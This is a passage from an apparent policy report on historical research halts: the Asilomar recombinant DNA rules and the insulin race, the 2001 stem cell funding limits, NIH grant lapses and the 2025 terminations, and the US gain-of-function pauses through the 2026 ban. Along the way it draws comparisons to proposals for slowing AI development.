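Ullrich's next move was closer to the kind of displacement people fear. In August 1978 the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to fund the UCSF work, and it soon sent him to one of its facilities in France, where containment rules were slightly laxer. His attempt failed too, partly because his materials were contaminated on the journey. A much more serious case followed in July 1980, when Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease,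 one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline had broken American rules on both recombinant DNA and human subjects. Investigators judged the breach deliberate, and he resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

Genentech won by building the gene chemically. The guidelines reflected a fear that DNA from living tissue might carry hidden viruses. A synthetic gene contains only what its makers put into it, and the guidelines did not cover it. Genentech worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco rather than in a germ warfare laboratory like the one Gilbert had needed. It hired two scientists near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to make the gene. An MIT team under Har Gobind Khorana had earlier needed nine years and 24 researchers to make an artificial gene, but Itakura's technique took weeks. The group practised on a simpler hormone, somatostatin, in 1977, and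 in August 1978 its bacteria produced human insulin, as Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* records.

It is uncertain how far the rules caused this outcome. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan", and Yi argues that someone else might have won without Asilomar. Stern puts more weight on focus. A synthetic gene yields the protein but reveals little about how the natural gene works, so it suited a company that needed a product better than it suited professors, who had biological questions to answer and students to train. Both explanations are plausible and compatible.

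This kind of displacement is hard to object to, because researchers who used the synthetic gene avoided the rules by removing the danger the rules addressed. A limit on AI training compute would not work as well, because a developer who reached the same capability with less compute would avoid the limit without removing the danger.

### Did the field catch up?

Some of the delayed effort went into related techniques. While the gene-splicing experiments were on hold, Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard, and Frederick Sanger and Alan Coulson in England, found much faster ways to read the order of the units in DNA. Stern estimates that the Harvard method cut the time by a factor of ten. Khorana's team also finished its artificial gene during the halt. The halt was not necessary for these advances, and Khorana's project had started years before it, but researchers had better tools when gene-splicing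 work resumed.

Progress was then very fast. In 1977 the president of Cetus, another early biotechnology company, thought that genetically engineered insulin was at least five years away, but Genentech made it the following year. This fits the idea of an overhang but cannot show that the halt caused one, because nearly everyone who could do the experiments had stopped, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Scientists had put frog genes into bacteria by 1974 but did not clone a mammalian gene until 1977. The moratorium and the rules probably account for part of that gap, and the difficulty of extracting enough insulin RNA accounts for some of the rest.

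### Why the rules loosened so quickly

In December 1978, two and a half years after the first guidelines, the NIH released a much looser version that also shifted the burden of proof onto those who wanted special precautions. It did so partly because most specialists had agreed by late 1977 that the laboratory strain of E. coli was a safe host. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was less likely to do anything in a bacterium.

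Competition between countries was another reason the NIH loosened its rules. In 1976 the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists, told the NIH that further tightening was unwarranted. In 1977 it pressed for looser rules, and French regulators allowed an experiment with DNA from a common virus in a P3 laboratory while American rules still required P4. At an NIH hearing that December, EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, pointed out that Europeans were already doing work that Americans could not, and the New York Times repeated the point. In January 1978 EMBO and the NIH convened virologists at Ascot, England, who concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus. The NIH adopted their advice with few changes.

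Little work had left the United States, but the prospect of losing it helped to weaken the rules. Some of the evidence also came late. EMBO had planned its own test of the danger, partly hoping to reduce the restrictions. Researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into plasmids and measured how well the plasmids infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, which supported the looser rules, but EMBO's committee could not cite the result until February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had changed them.

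The change came after some people had already planned for strict rules. EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg finished a high-containment building in November 1977, on a budget of about five million marks. By November 1980 no scientist had asked to use it for P4 work, although its P3 rooms were crowded.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers see Asilomar as a model of restraint because scientists saw a possible danger before anyone was harmed, stopped voluntarily, and restarted under rules they could adjust as they learned more. When the Heidelberg laboratory opened in 1978, the West German president, Walter Scheel, said he would welcome the scientists' approach becoming a model for planning research. The research went ahead, and human insulin became the technology's first commercial health product, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

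Critics reply that the scientists considered only a narrow question and kept the decision to themselves. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the military use of gene splicing. Neither subject was obscure, and the press had been arguing about "human genetic engineering" since the early 1970s, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Tooze, who attended, doubted the participants' competence even on the narrow question. He said in 1976 that most of them knew almost nothing about how E. coli causes disease, and he thought it debatable whether technical experts should set policy at all.

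The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived this criticism. Yi argues that the moratorium dealt with biological hazards but missed the commercial motives already evident in the patent application. Cassata and de Chadarevian show how EMBO used the episode for decades to promote itself as an adviser to governments. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) begins with Berg declining to say whether he regretted raising the alarm.

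The critics are right about what Asilomar left out, but its narrow scope probably helped end the moratorium. Experiments can settle whether a bacterium survives outside a laboratory but not whether people should redesign their children, and a moratorium that waited for an answer to the second question might never have ended. The public still joined the debate through the Cambridge council, the bills in Congress and a forum at the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977, where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned".

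In October 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, American radio programmes revived the comparison. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) presented slowing AI as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) followed a day later.

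The biologists solved that problem in 1974 under easy conditions. They gave up a few types of experiment for some months, in a field with no products, and anyone who cheated would have had to publish to gain anything. An AI company can train a model in private and sell access to it. Its rivals also have reason to share the suspicion Weissmann reported, since the companies asking for a slowdown are mostly the ones in the lead. The insulin race is a closer match to AI, because by then there was money to be made and the competing groups had different backers. All three groups looked for ways around the P4 rule, but there is no record that any of them broke it by cloning natural human DNA in the United States.

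## Limits and gaps in US research funding: embryonic stem cells and lapsed grants

The NIH could hold gene-splicing researchers to its rules because it funded them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush also used federal funding to limit research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. His objection was moral, since extracting the cells destroys an embryo, and had nothing to do with accidents. Scientists with other sources of money could carry on, so the episode shows what happens when one large funder withdraws from part of a field. NIH grants also lapse by accident when money arrives late, and those gaps provide some of the best evidence on how a short interruption affects a laboratory's staff.

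### The 2001 rule

James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The group used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, because a 1995 law barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos. The Clinton administration's lawyers then decided that the law did not cover work on cells someone else had already extracted, and in August 2000 the NIH invited grant applications. The NIH planned to review them in March 2001, but the new Bush administration put the review on hold.

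Bush's compromise let federal grants pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells that descends from one embryo and keeps dividing in the laboratory. Federal grants could not pay for making new lines or studying them, but states, companies and charities could fund both.

The rule allowed the field's first federal grants, which came to about $24 million in 2005. Many scientists still saw it as a restriction, because they had expected to choose their own cells. Most of the approved lines were contaminated by the mouse cells they had been grown on, so few were useful for treating patients. Scientists who wanted newer lines needed private money, and if their laboratories also held federal grants, they needed separate premises. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort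 in the field because it took time and resources from his other work. President Obama ended the rule in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new lines that December.

### How far American research fell behind

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how the rule affected American research output. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important pre-rule papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating citing papers with an American corresponding author from the rest. The American share could fall simply because science was growing faster elsewhere, so they made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in the United States in 1998 but faced no new limits, and its methods were so different that stem cell researchers could not easily switch to it.

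To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose that American and foreign authors each published 100 papers a year citing the stem cell work before the rule, and that afterwards the Americans published 120 and the foreigners 300. The ratio of American to foreign papers has fallen from 1 to 0.4. If the ratio in RNA interference fell from 1 to 0.8 over the same years, the general spread of science explains part of the drop. The estimated effect is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which means that American stem cell research is at half the level it would otherwise have reached, even though it grew from 100 papers a year to 120.

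On this measure, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The drop in 2001 is suspiciously early, because Bush announced the rule in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but even that left little time, so something other than policy may have contributed. The ratio also falls when foreign research speeds up, and Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field. The estimates therefore probably overstate how much work Americans gave up.

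Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with other comparison groups. Papers from the same issues of the same journals gave similar results. With research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because laboratories could easily switch between that research and work on embryonic stem cells. But switching should have increased the adult and animal research and made the shortfall look bigger. The smaller shortfall suggests that the rule also held back that research, perhaps because many laboratories used both kinds of cell.

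The recovery came while the rule was still in force, so scientists were adapting to the limit rather than catching up after it ended. American output returned to roughly its expected level but did not clearly exceed it, so the field did not make up the missing papers. The data end in 2007, two years before Obama's order lifted the rule, and cannot show whether lifting it led to a burst of work. They also do not cover safety practice.

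### What replaced the federal money

Rich universities recovered first. Output at the 25 top-ranked American universities fell in 2002 and 2003, then recovered almost completely. Their average shortfall was about 33%, compared with 46% at other American institutions, which had only partly recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support for it by 2006. It kept the embryonic work physically separate from federally funded work. Raising the money and building duplicate laboratories took a few years, which fits the timing of the recovery. Nationally, private funding for the field seems to have roughly matched federal funding.

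State funding was potentially much larger than federal funding but came later. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds over ten years for stem cell research and gave priority to embryonic cells. Spread evenly, that would have been $300 million a year, more than ten times the federal figure for 2005. But no state awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, and by 2007 only a small part of the money states had approved had reached researchers. State grants cannot have started a recovery that began in 2004, although the promise of them may have persuaded some scientists to stay in the field.

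Some of the work moved abroad through collaboration. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect, while papers with only American authors fell the most. A partner in Israel, Singapore, Sweden or Britain could handle new cell lines under more permissive rules while the American laboratory did other parts of the project. This shift was limited because foreign governments spent much less on the field and only a handful of laboratories could isolate the cells and keep them alive. Furman and colleagues counted co-authors, so their figures do not show how many scientists left the country.

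The limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research slowed researchers who depended on federal grants and had much less effect on those who could find other money. Withdrawing government funding from AI research would slow frontier training even less, because private investors pay for most of it.

### What a late grant does to the staff

The stem cell study counts papers, so it does not show what happened to the people who would have written them. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) follows laboratory staff after lapses in the R01, the NIH's standard research grant, which a laboratory has to renew every few years. It counts a laboratory as interrupted if its funding lapsed for more than 30 days, and it concentrates on laboratories with only one R01. University payment records show who worked in each laboratory, and tax and earnings records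 show what happened to them afterwards. A difference-in-differences analysis compares staff of interrupted laboratories with staff whose funding continued.

A gap in funding raised the probability that someone had no paid work in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. The 2020 census and publication records suggest that about half of the additional people without US jobs left the country for good and became 90% less likely to publish in any given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), who have finished a PhD but do not yet run a laboratory. People whose funding lapsed but who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had not lapsed.

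The effect on employment was still there five years later, so most of the people lost did not return when funding resumed. Short gaps did about as much harm as long ones.

Tham and colleagues could not assign funding gaps at random. Subtracting each group's earlier record removes lasting differences between laboratories, but a laboratory whose research was already going badly might have been slower to win its renewal, and some of its staff might have left anyway. However, tax records show what people did rather than what they said they would do, and few studies of interrupted research have data as good.

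### The 2025 terminations

In early 2025 the NIH began cancelling grants mid-project, which it had previously done rarely and usually for misconduct or other serious violations, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes. The agency told Scientific American that it was ending funding "not aligned" with its priorities (*U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future*). Oliveira et al. (2026) counted 2,291 terminated grants and $2.45 billion withdrawn (*How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*). Researchers had already spent about 52% of the grants' funding, so many projects stopped roughly halfway. The NIH froze another 1,534 grants between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*.

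Many of the cuts did not last. On 16 June 2025 a federal judge ruled against hundreds of them, and Congress largely refused to approve the president's proposed cuts for 2026. But the money was slow to return. In a survey by the health news site STAT, reported by Healthcare Brew (2026), 35% of researchers whose grants the NIH had cut or delayed said they had recovered all their funding by the end of 2025, 26% said they had recovered some, and 27% said they had recovered none. The NIH also supported over 2,700 fewer projects in fiscal 2025, about a 15% cut in competitive grants, and new competitive grants fell by more than half in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

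The evidence on people is weaker than Tham and colleagues' because it comes mostly from surveys. In March 2025, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked biomedical PhD students and postdocs about their current plans and their plans six months earlier (*Before the Exodus?*, 2026). The share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%. Respondents may have remembered the past as rosier than it was, but about a quarter of them had answered a question about satisfaction with their PhD before the end of 2024, and those answers gave no sign of this, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). A bigger problem is that only 916 of the more than 13,000 people contacted replied. Sadun also acknowledged that people do not always do what they say they will.

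In a Boston Globe survey of NIH-funded scientists in Massachusetts, one-third of respondents had already laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions in other countries, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. The response rate was again low, with about 370 replies from nearly 4,000 scientists, according to MassINC Polling Group's *MPG partners with The Boston Globe to survey NIH grantees in Massachusetts*. Those who had lost the most were probably the most likely to reply.

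The 2025 terminations could do more lasting damage than an ordinary funding gap, because the people affected did not know whether the money would return. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes doctoral students whose fellowships went through freezes, appeals and reinstatements. Even researchers who had kept their grants had reason to look elsewhere. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the uncertainty remained after the victories in court and Congress and made long-term research impossible to plan.

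### Why a short halt lasts longer than its dates

When funding stops, a laboratory usually keeps its equipment and notes, but its staff need a salary and may take jobs elsewhere. Those who leave may not return when the grant arrives, and the laboratory then has to find and train replacements.

Suppose a laboratory of five people stands idle for three months and loses 15 person-months of work. If one person leaves for good, the head of the laboratory might need six months after the restart to find a replacement, who might then work at half speed for a year. The laboratory loses another 6 + 6 = 12 person-months. The total is 27, equal to closing the whole laboratory for more than five months, and the laboratory is not back to full strength until 21 months after the halt began. These numbers are made up, but replacing someone would take just as much work away from the laboratory after a one-month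 halt. The total loss would then be 5 + 12 = 17 person-months, more than three times the work lost while the laboratory was idle. This is probably why Tham and colleagues found that short gaps did about as much harm as long ones.

An increase of 3 percentage points means that a funding gap pushes about one extra person out of American employment for every seven five-person laboratories. Most laboratories lose nobody this way, but a few lose the only person who knew how to do a particular task. The 3-point figure excludes people who moved to another American employer, so total turnover was probably higher.

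Replacing people is harder when many laboratories are in trouble at once. The University of Pennsylvania froze hiring on 10 March 2025, and by 19 March the University of California system had frozen new faculty and staff searches, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the empty Harvard laboratory of Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist who estimates that losing his funding set him back a decade. He would like a younger scientist to take over the laboratory, but Harvard has a hiring freeze.

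Some losses are harder to count. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* reported that a team at the University of California, San Diego, which surveyed 941 investigators with terminated grants, warned that even a temporary stop-work order could damage relationships built over years with the communities taking part in studies. The lead author, Rebecca Fielding-Miller, also feared losing the investigators' trainees and their future work. None of these studies measured safety, but staff turnover could also affect it, since experienced people know which written procedures matter and which equipment is unreliable.

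Los Alamos could quickly reassemble a testing team after the nuclear moratorium because its people had moved to other projects within the laboratory. Who pays the salaries therefore matters at least as much as how long the halt lasts. An AI company that stopped its largest training runs could keep paying its researchers, while a laboratory with one lapsed grant usually cannot. But if only that company stopped, its rivals would still be hiring, and researchers who wanted to keep training large models could join them.

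## Halts to gain-of-function research, 2012–2026

The American government has also used its grants to stop research that it feared could start a pandemic. Flu researchers had already acted on the same fear in January 2012, when they paused certain bird flu experiments for what they said would be 60 days. Federal funding pauses followed in 2014 and 2025. In July 2026 the White House announced a lasting ban, which agencies had not yet put into practice by late November. All four halts concerned "gain-of-function" research, and people still argue about what that term means.

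### Drawing the line

Broadly, gain-of-function research is any work that changes an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. The dispute is over the small part in which scientists make a germ more contagious or deadly, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed calling this part "gain-of-function research of concern", according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

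There is no settled definition of risky gain-of-function research. The US Government Accountability Office included any change to a microbe, even the removal of a trait, that could raise the risk of illness or death in people. It therefore counted work on a self-spreading vaccine meant to protect wild animals from Ebola, although the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach humans.

A government can define the research it restricts by listing germs or by describing outcomes. A list is easy to check, but it misses a dangerous experiment on a germ that nobody thought to include. A description of outcomes would cover that experiment, but someone has to predict the result before doing the work. American rules have moved from lists towards outcomes, and each move has brought more research under the rules.

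| Halt | Who imposed it | What it stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The researchers | Experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals | A year, though announced as 60 days |
| 2014 | The White House, through funding agencies | Federally funded work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | Just over three years |
| 2025 | The president, by executive order | Federally funded work that might make any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or contagious | Still in force in late November 2026 |
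| 2026 | The White House | Federal funding for seven kinds of outcome in any biological agent | No end date |

### The flu researchers' 60 days

In 2011 the public learned that teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them. The results suggested that it could evolve to do so, and critics worried that the papers would show others how to make such a virus. On 20 January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a pause on making such viruses, though they went on studying strains found in nature.

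The researchers announced a 60-day pause but extended it, and lifted it on 23 January 2013 after about six times as long. Accounts that give its length as 60 days are repeating the announcement. Yandell confirms in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause ended the month before the US government published new policies on 21 February. Laboratories that relied on US funding had to wait for those policies before they could restart.

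The experiments probably did not move to other laboratories, because the groups best able to do them had all stopped. No breach is known, but nobody was checking. Both teams published their existing results in 2012, during the halt, so it did not keep those results from anyone. Probably few people lost their jobs, because flu laboratories had plenty of other work, but nobody seems to have counted.

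The researchers paused to give governments time to decide how to oversee the work, and the American government used that time. In 2012 it issued a policy on "dual-use" research, meaning work whose results others could misuse, and it issued two more documents after the pause ended. The researchers could not have known at the start how long this would take. If they had ended the pause on schedule, they would have restarted before the rules existed.

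### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014 the White House science office stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or harmful. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause followed the H5N1 debate and a series of accidents in government laboratories, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the accidents were unrelated to the H5N1 studies. The accidents showed that good laboratories make mistakes, which is a reason to worry about any dangerous germ.

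NIH could withhold new money but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-264*. Agency heads could exempt a project they judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts. Seven later received exemptions, and the other 11 had to wait. The exemptions suggest either that the pause was defined too broadly or that some risky work was too useful to stop.

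In January 2017, after 27 months of studies and meetings, the White House published guidance that would let agencies lift the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, then took until December to adopt its own review process, so the halt lasted almost a year after the government had settled on its general approach.

No study appears to have isolated the pause's effect on research output or on where the work was done. The method that Furman and colleagues applied to stem cells would be hard to use here. They had thousands of papers to count, whereas this pause stopped 11 projects, so one project moving to a foreign laboratory would noticeably change the result. Publication dates are also an unreliable guide to the pause's effect. In 2015, during the pause, a team published a study of a hybrid coronavirus that could infect human airway cells, which GAO counts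 as gain-of-function research of concern. But the team had begun the experiments before the pause, and NIH let the study continue.

The pause did not bind foreign governments or private funders, so scientists with other funding could legally continue. We don't know whether any did, and there is no reliable count of researchers who left the field or considered leaving. Tham and colleagues' work on late grants gives reason to expect that some left, since even short gaps pushed people out, but a laboratory that lost one of several virus projects was better off than one that lost its only grant.

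### Did three years produce better oversight?

The main product of the pause was the HHS framework of December 2017. It required a department-level group to review any proposal expected to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before HHS would fund it. Such a pathogen is a germ that could already spread widely and kill many people, and that an experiment would make more contagious or deadly. The group weighed the risks and benefits and examined the applicant's safety plans. Before the pause, HHS had no such process for coronaviruses.

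NIH had referred only four projects for review by July 2025. Three went ahead after changes or the removal of some experiments, and HHS did not fund the fourth. In two of the four cases, the group found no less risky way to answer the same question but still recommended changes that would lower the risk and raise the benefit. The review's designers wanted this result, which is better than refusing every project or approving them without scrutiny.

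It is hard to know why there were only four referrals in more than seven years. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to qualify, scientists may have redesigned their proposals to avoid the review, or NIH staff may have missed projects they should have referred. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms for deciding which proposals to refer, because reviewers could read the existing ones differently. It also recommended that HHS publish more about who sat on the review group and how they applied the criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that the government's own advisers had similar complaints after three years of work on reforms.

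In Senate testimony, Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, defended the system as arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world (Wolinetz 2024). She pointed out that officials had spent years on each policy and consulted widely. She was probably right about the comparison with other countries. But a slow and careful process is hard on people whose work is stopped until it finishes, and this one left basic terms undefined.

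The government tried again in May 2024, with a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens. Two experts who usually disagree were both fairly pleased this time. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus in the New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller 2024), marking it down because the public would still see little detail about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who worries about impeding useful research, also welcomed it but said its success depended on how officials interpreted it. No halt was in force while the government wrote the policy, which weakens the idea that writing better rules requires a halt.

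### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis studies

Laboratories were due to start following the 2024 policy on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In July, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime, so the halt made oversight of the remaining research less certain for a time.

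NIH issued its first instructions two days after the order, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), and on 18 June it set out how it would terminate or suspend projects. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", in the wording that the University of Maine gave its scientists in *Biosafety* (2025). The definition does not mention pandemics and, read literally, could cover a small change to a slow-spreading, treatable germ.

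NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of which involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis is a serious disease, but it spreads slowly, antibiotics can cure it, and scientists don't usually regard it as a pandemic threat. Other suspended projects used no germs and studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses. NIH later suspended at least a few more projects.

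Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, said that every suspended award had passed peer review and met the existing safety rules. Its director, Mark Harrington, called the approach "a poison arrow directed at infectious disease more broadly". The American Society for Microbiology and other groups, 40 organisations in all, told NIH that the suspensions would make it harder to develop treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025). These groups represent the people who lost funding, but the list of projects largely supports their criticism. A halt meant to prevent pandemics should not fall mainly on tuberculosis research. Some suspensions have a narrower defence, because a strain that resists every drug would be dangerous even if it spread slowly, but this does not justify suspending the antibody studies.

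Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order at first, while other scientists called its wording vague and too broad. The White House missed its own four-month deadline for a replacement policy, which is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The suspensions stayed in place throughout. Nobody has published a count of staff who left. If Tham and colleagues' average effect held, and each project supported five people, 40 suspended projects would push about six extra people out of American employment (40 × 5 × 0.03). The true figure could be much higher, because these gaps have lasted much longer than most, or lower if the laboratories had other grants.

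### The 2026 ban

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the temporary suspension with a permanent rule. It bars federal funding for work that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
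- weakening useful immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or more contagious;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Work that "could potentially" lead to one of these results falls into a second category. The applicant must submit a safety plan, and a new independent body must review the work and confirm that it will not become the forbidden kind. Scientists must declare in writing which category their proposals belong to, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations of no concern. If an experiment unexpectedly enters the forbidden category, its leader must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that fails to recognise and report a case can lose its federal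 grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The policy addresses some of the old complaints. NIH had both funded research and decided which projects needed a higher review. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, said that agencies would no longer review their own work. The review body must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. GAO had asked for better oversight of this kind, though Infection Control Today (2026) quoted an expert who asked what specific gap another committee would fill.

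The boundary between restricted and permitted research is still the weak point of the new U.S. rules. The rules deliberately replace lists with a "risk-based approach", so an experiment's treatment now depends on whether its danger is judged substantial, possible or highly unlikely. Gronvall objected that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will do, which is why they do it. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Their agreement on this point is significant because Lipsitch had supported the 2025 order and Gronvall had not. ASM (2026) said that the banned categories were broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks.

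AI regulators face a similar choice. A limit on training compute resembles a list, while a ban on training models with dangerous capabilities resembles the 2026 policy. Under such a ban, developers would have to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and would face heavy penalties for guessing wrong. Cautious developers would probably avoid some safe work as a result.

The policy also tries to stop halted work from moving elsewhere. Under the 2001 stem cell rule, a university could do the forbidden work with private money in separate rooms. Now a university that takes federal money for life sciences must screen all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report risky projects every year. Agencies may not fund work in countries the government considers a concern, and must check safety standards in the others. A company with no federal grants can still do the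 research, because a wider ban would need a new law. Purely computational work, including the design of new agents, is also mostly exempt, though the policy applies once someone with federal funds proposes to make one. If the ban displaces research, it will probably move to such companies, to computational work, or to foreign laboratories that have never needed American money.

The ban had not properly begun by late November 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that it was due to take effect in mid-November. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to send guidance to universities, but another passage of the policy gives them 180 days to issue guidance, which would be 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences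 Research* (2026) says that the projects suspended in 2025 will stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements, and can then enter the new review. In late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described them as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance.

These scientists may therefore have to wait first for reviewers and then for a review. A university must set up its own committee and complete a full assessment before the body begins its review, which should take no more than 90 days "to the extent practicable". Emergency research can get an answer in 30 days. Even if guidance had appeared on 1 December and a project had gone straight to the body, a 90-day review would have ended in March 2027, some 20 months after the June 2025 suspension notice.

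NIH has meanwhile proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar. The replacement, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. Consultation closed in October. The proposal may do more for everyday laboratory safety than the ban, because it covers routine accidents with ordinary germs, like those that set off the 2014 pause. NIH could have written the proposal without halting any research.

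### Were the halts justified?

Supporters of a halt point first to the size of a possible disaster, since a virus that spreads easily could reach everyone, while an accident with a toxic chemical harms the people nearby. GAO found broad agreement in the literature that such research carries risks of accident and misuse, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed agreed. Publication adds another danger, because other people can use the results and nobody can take them back. Two of the articles GAO reviewed also argued that the work on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug. On this view, a halt sacrifices little and might prevent a catastrophe. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) similarly defends the ban as protection for American lives.

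Opponents of the halts reply that viruses also mutate in nature, without any containment. Since 2024 the United States has recorded 41 human cases of bird flu linked to dairy herds, and knowing which mutations to look for could help officials respond before the virus spreads between people. According to one report that GAO reviewed, some of this knowledge can't be obtained without gain-of-function research. Seven of the eight experts thought the research had advanced science, though one of them called the advances incremental. Four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, and one expert said it had let scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus to test a vaccine. The halts of 2014 and 2025 also stopped useful work that posed little risk of a pandemic.

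Much of the disagreement is about how likely the research is to start a pandemic, which nobody knows. Suppose that ten laboratories do the riskiest work for ten years, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 deaths. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is 100. The benefits are just as uncertain, because they depend on a natural pandemic occurring and on the research helping to shorten it. A natural pandemic that killed 10 million people over two years would kill about 96,000 a week, so shortening it by a week would save almost as many lives as the research would be expected to take at the higher risk.

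The safety record cannot settle the question. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively come from this research. But if the risk were 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year, there would be about a 99% chance of no pandemic in a hundred laboratory-years, so both sides should expect a clean record. The record is also disputed. One of the eight experts was convinced "beyond a reasonable doubt" that gain-of-function research caused COVID-19. Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too, such as natural spread from animals. The remaining six named no incident that had definitively resulted from the research.

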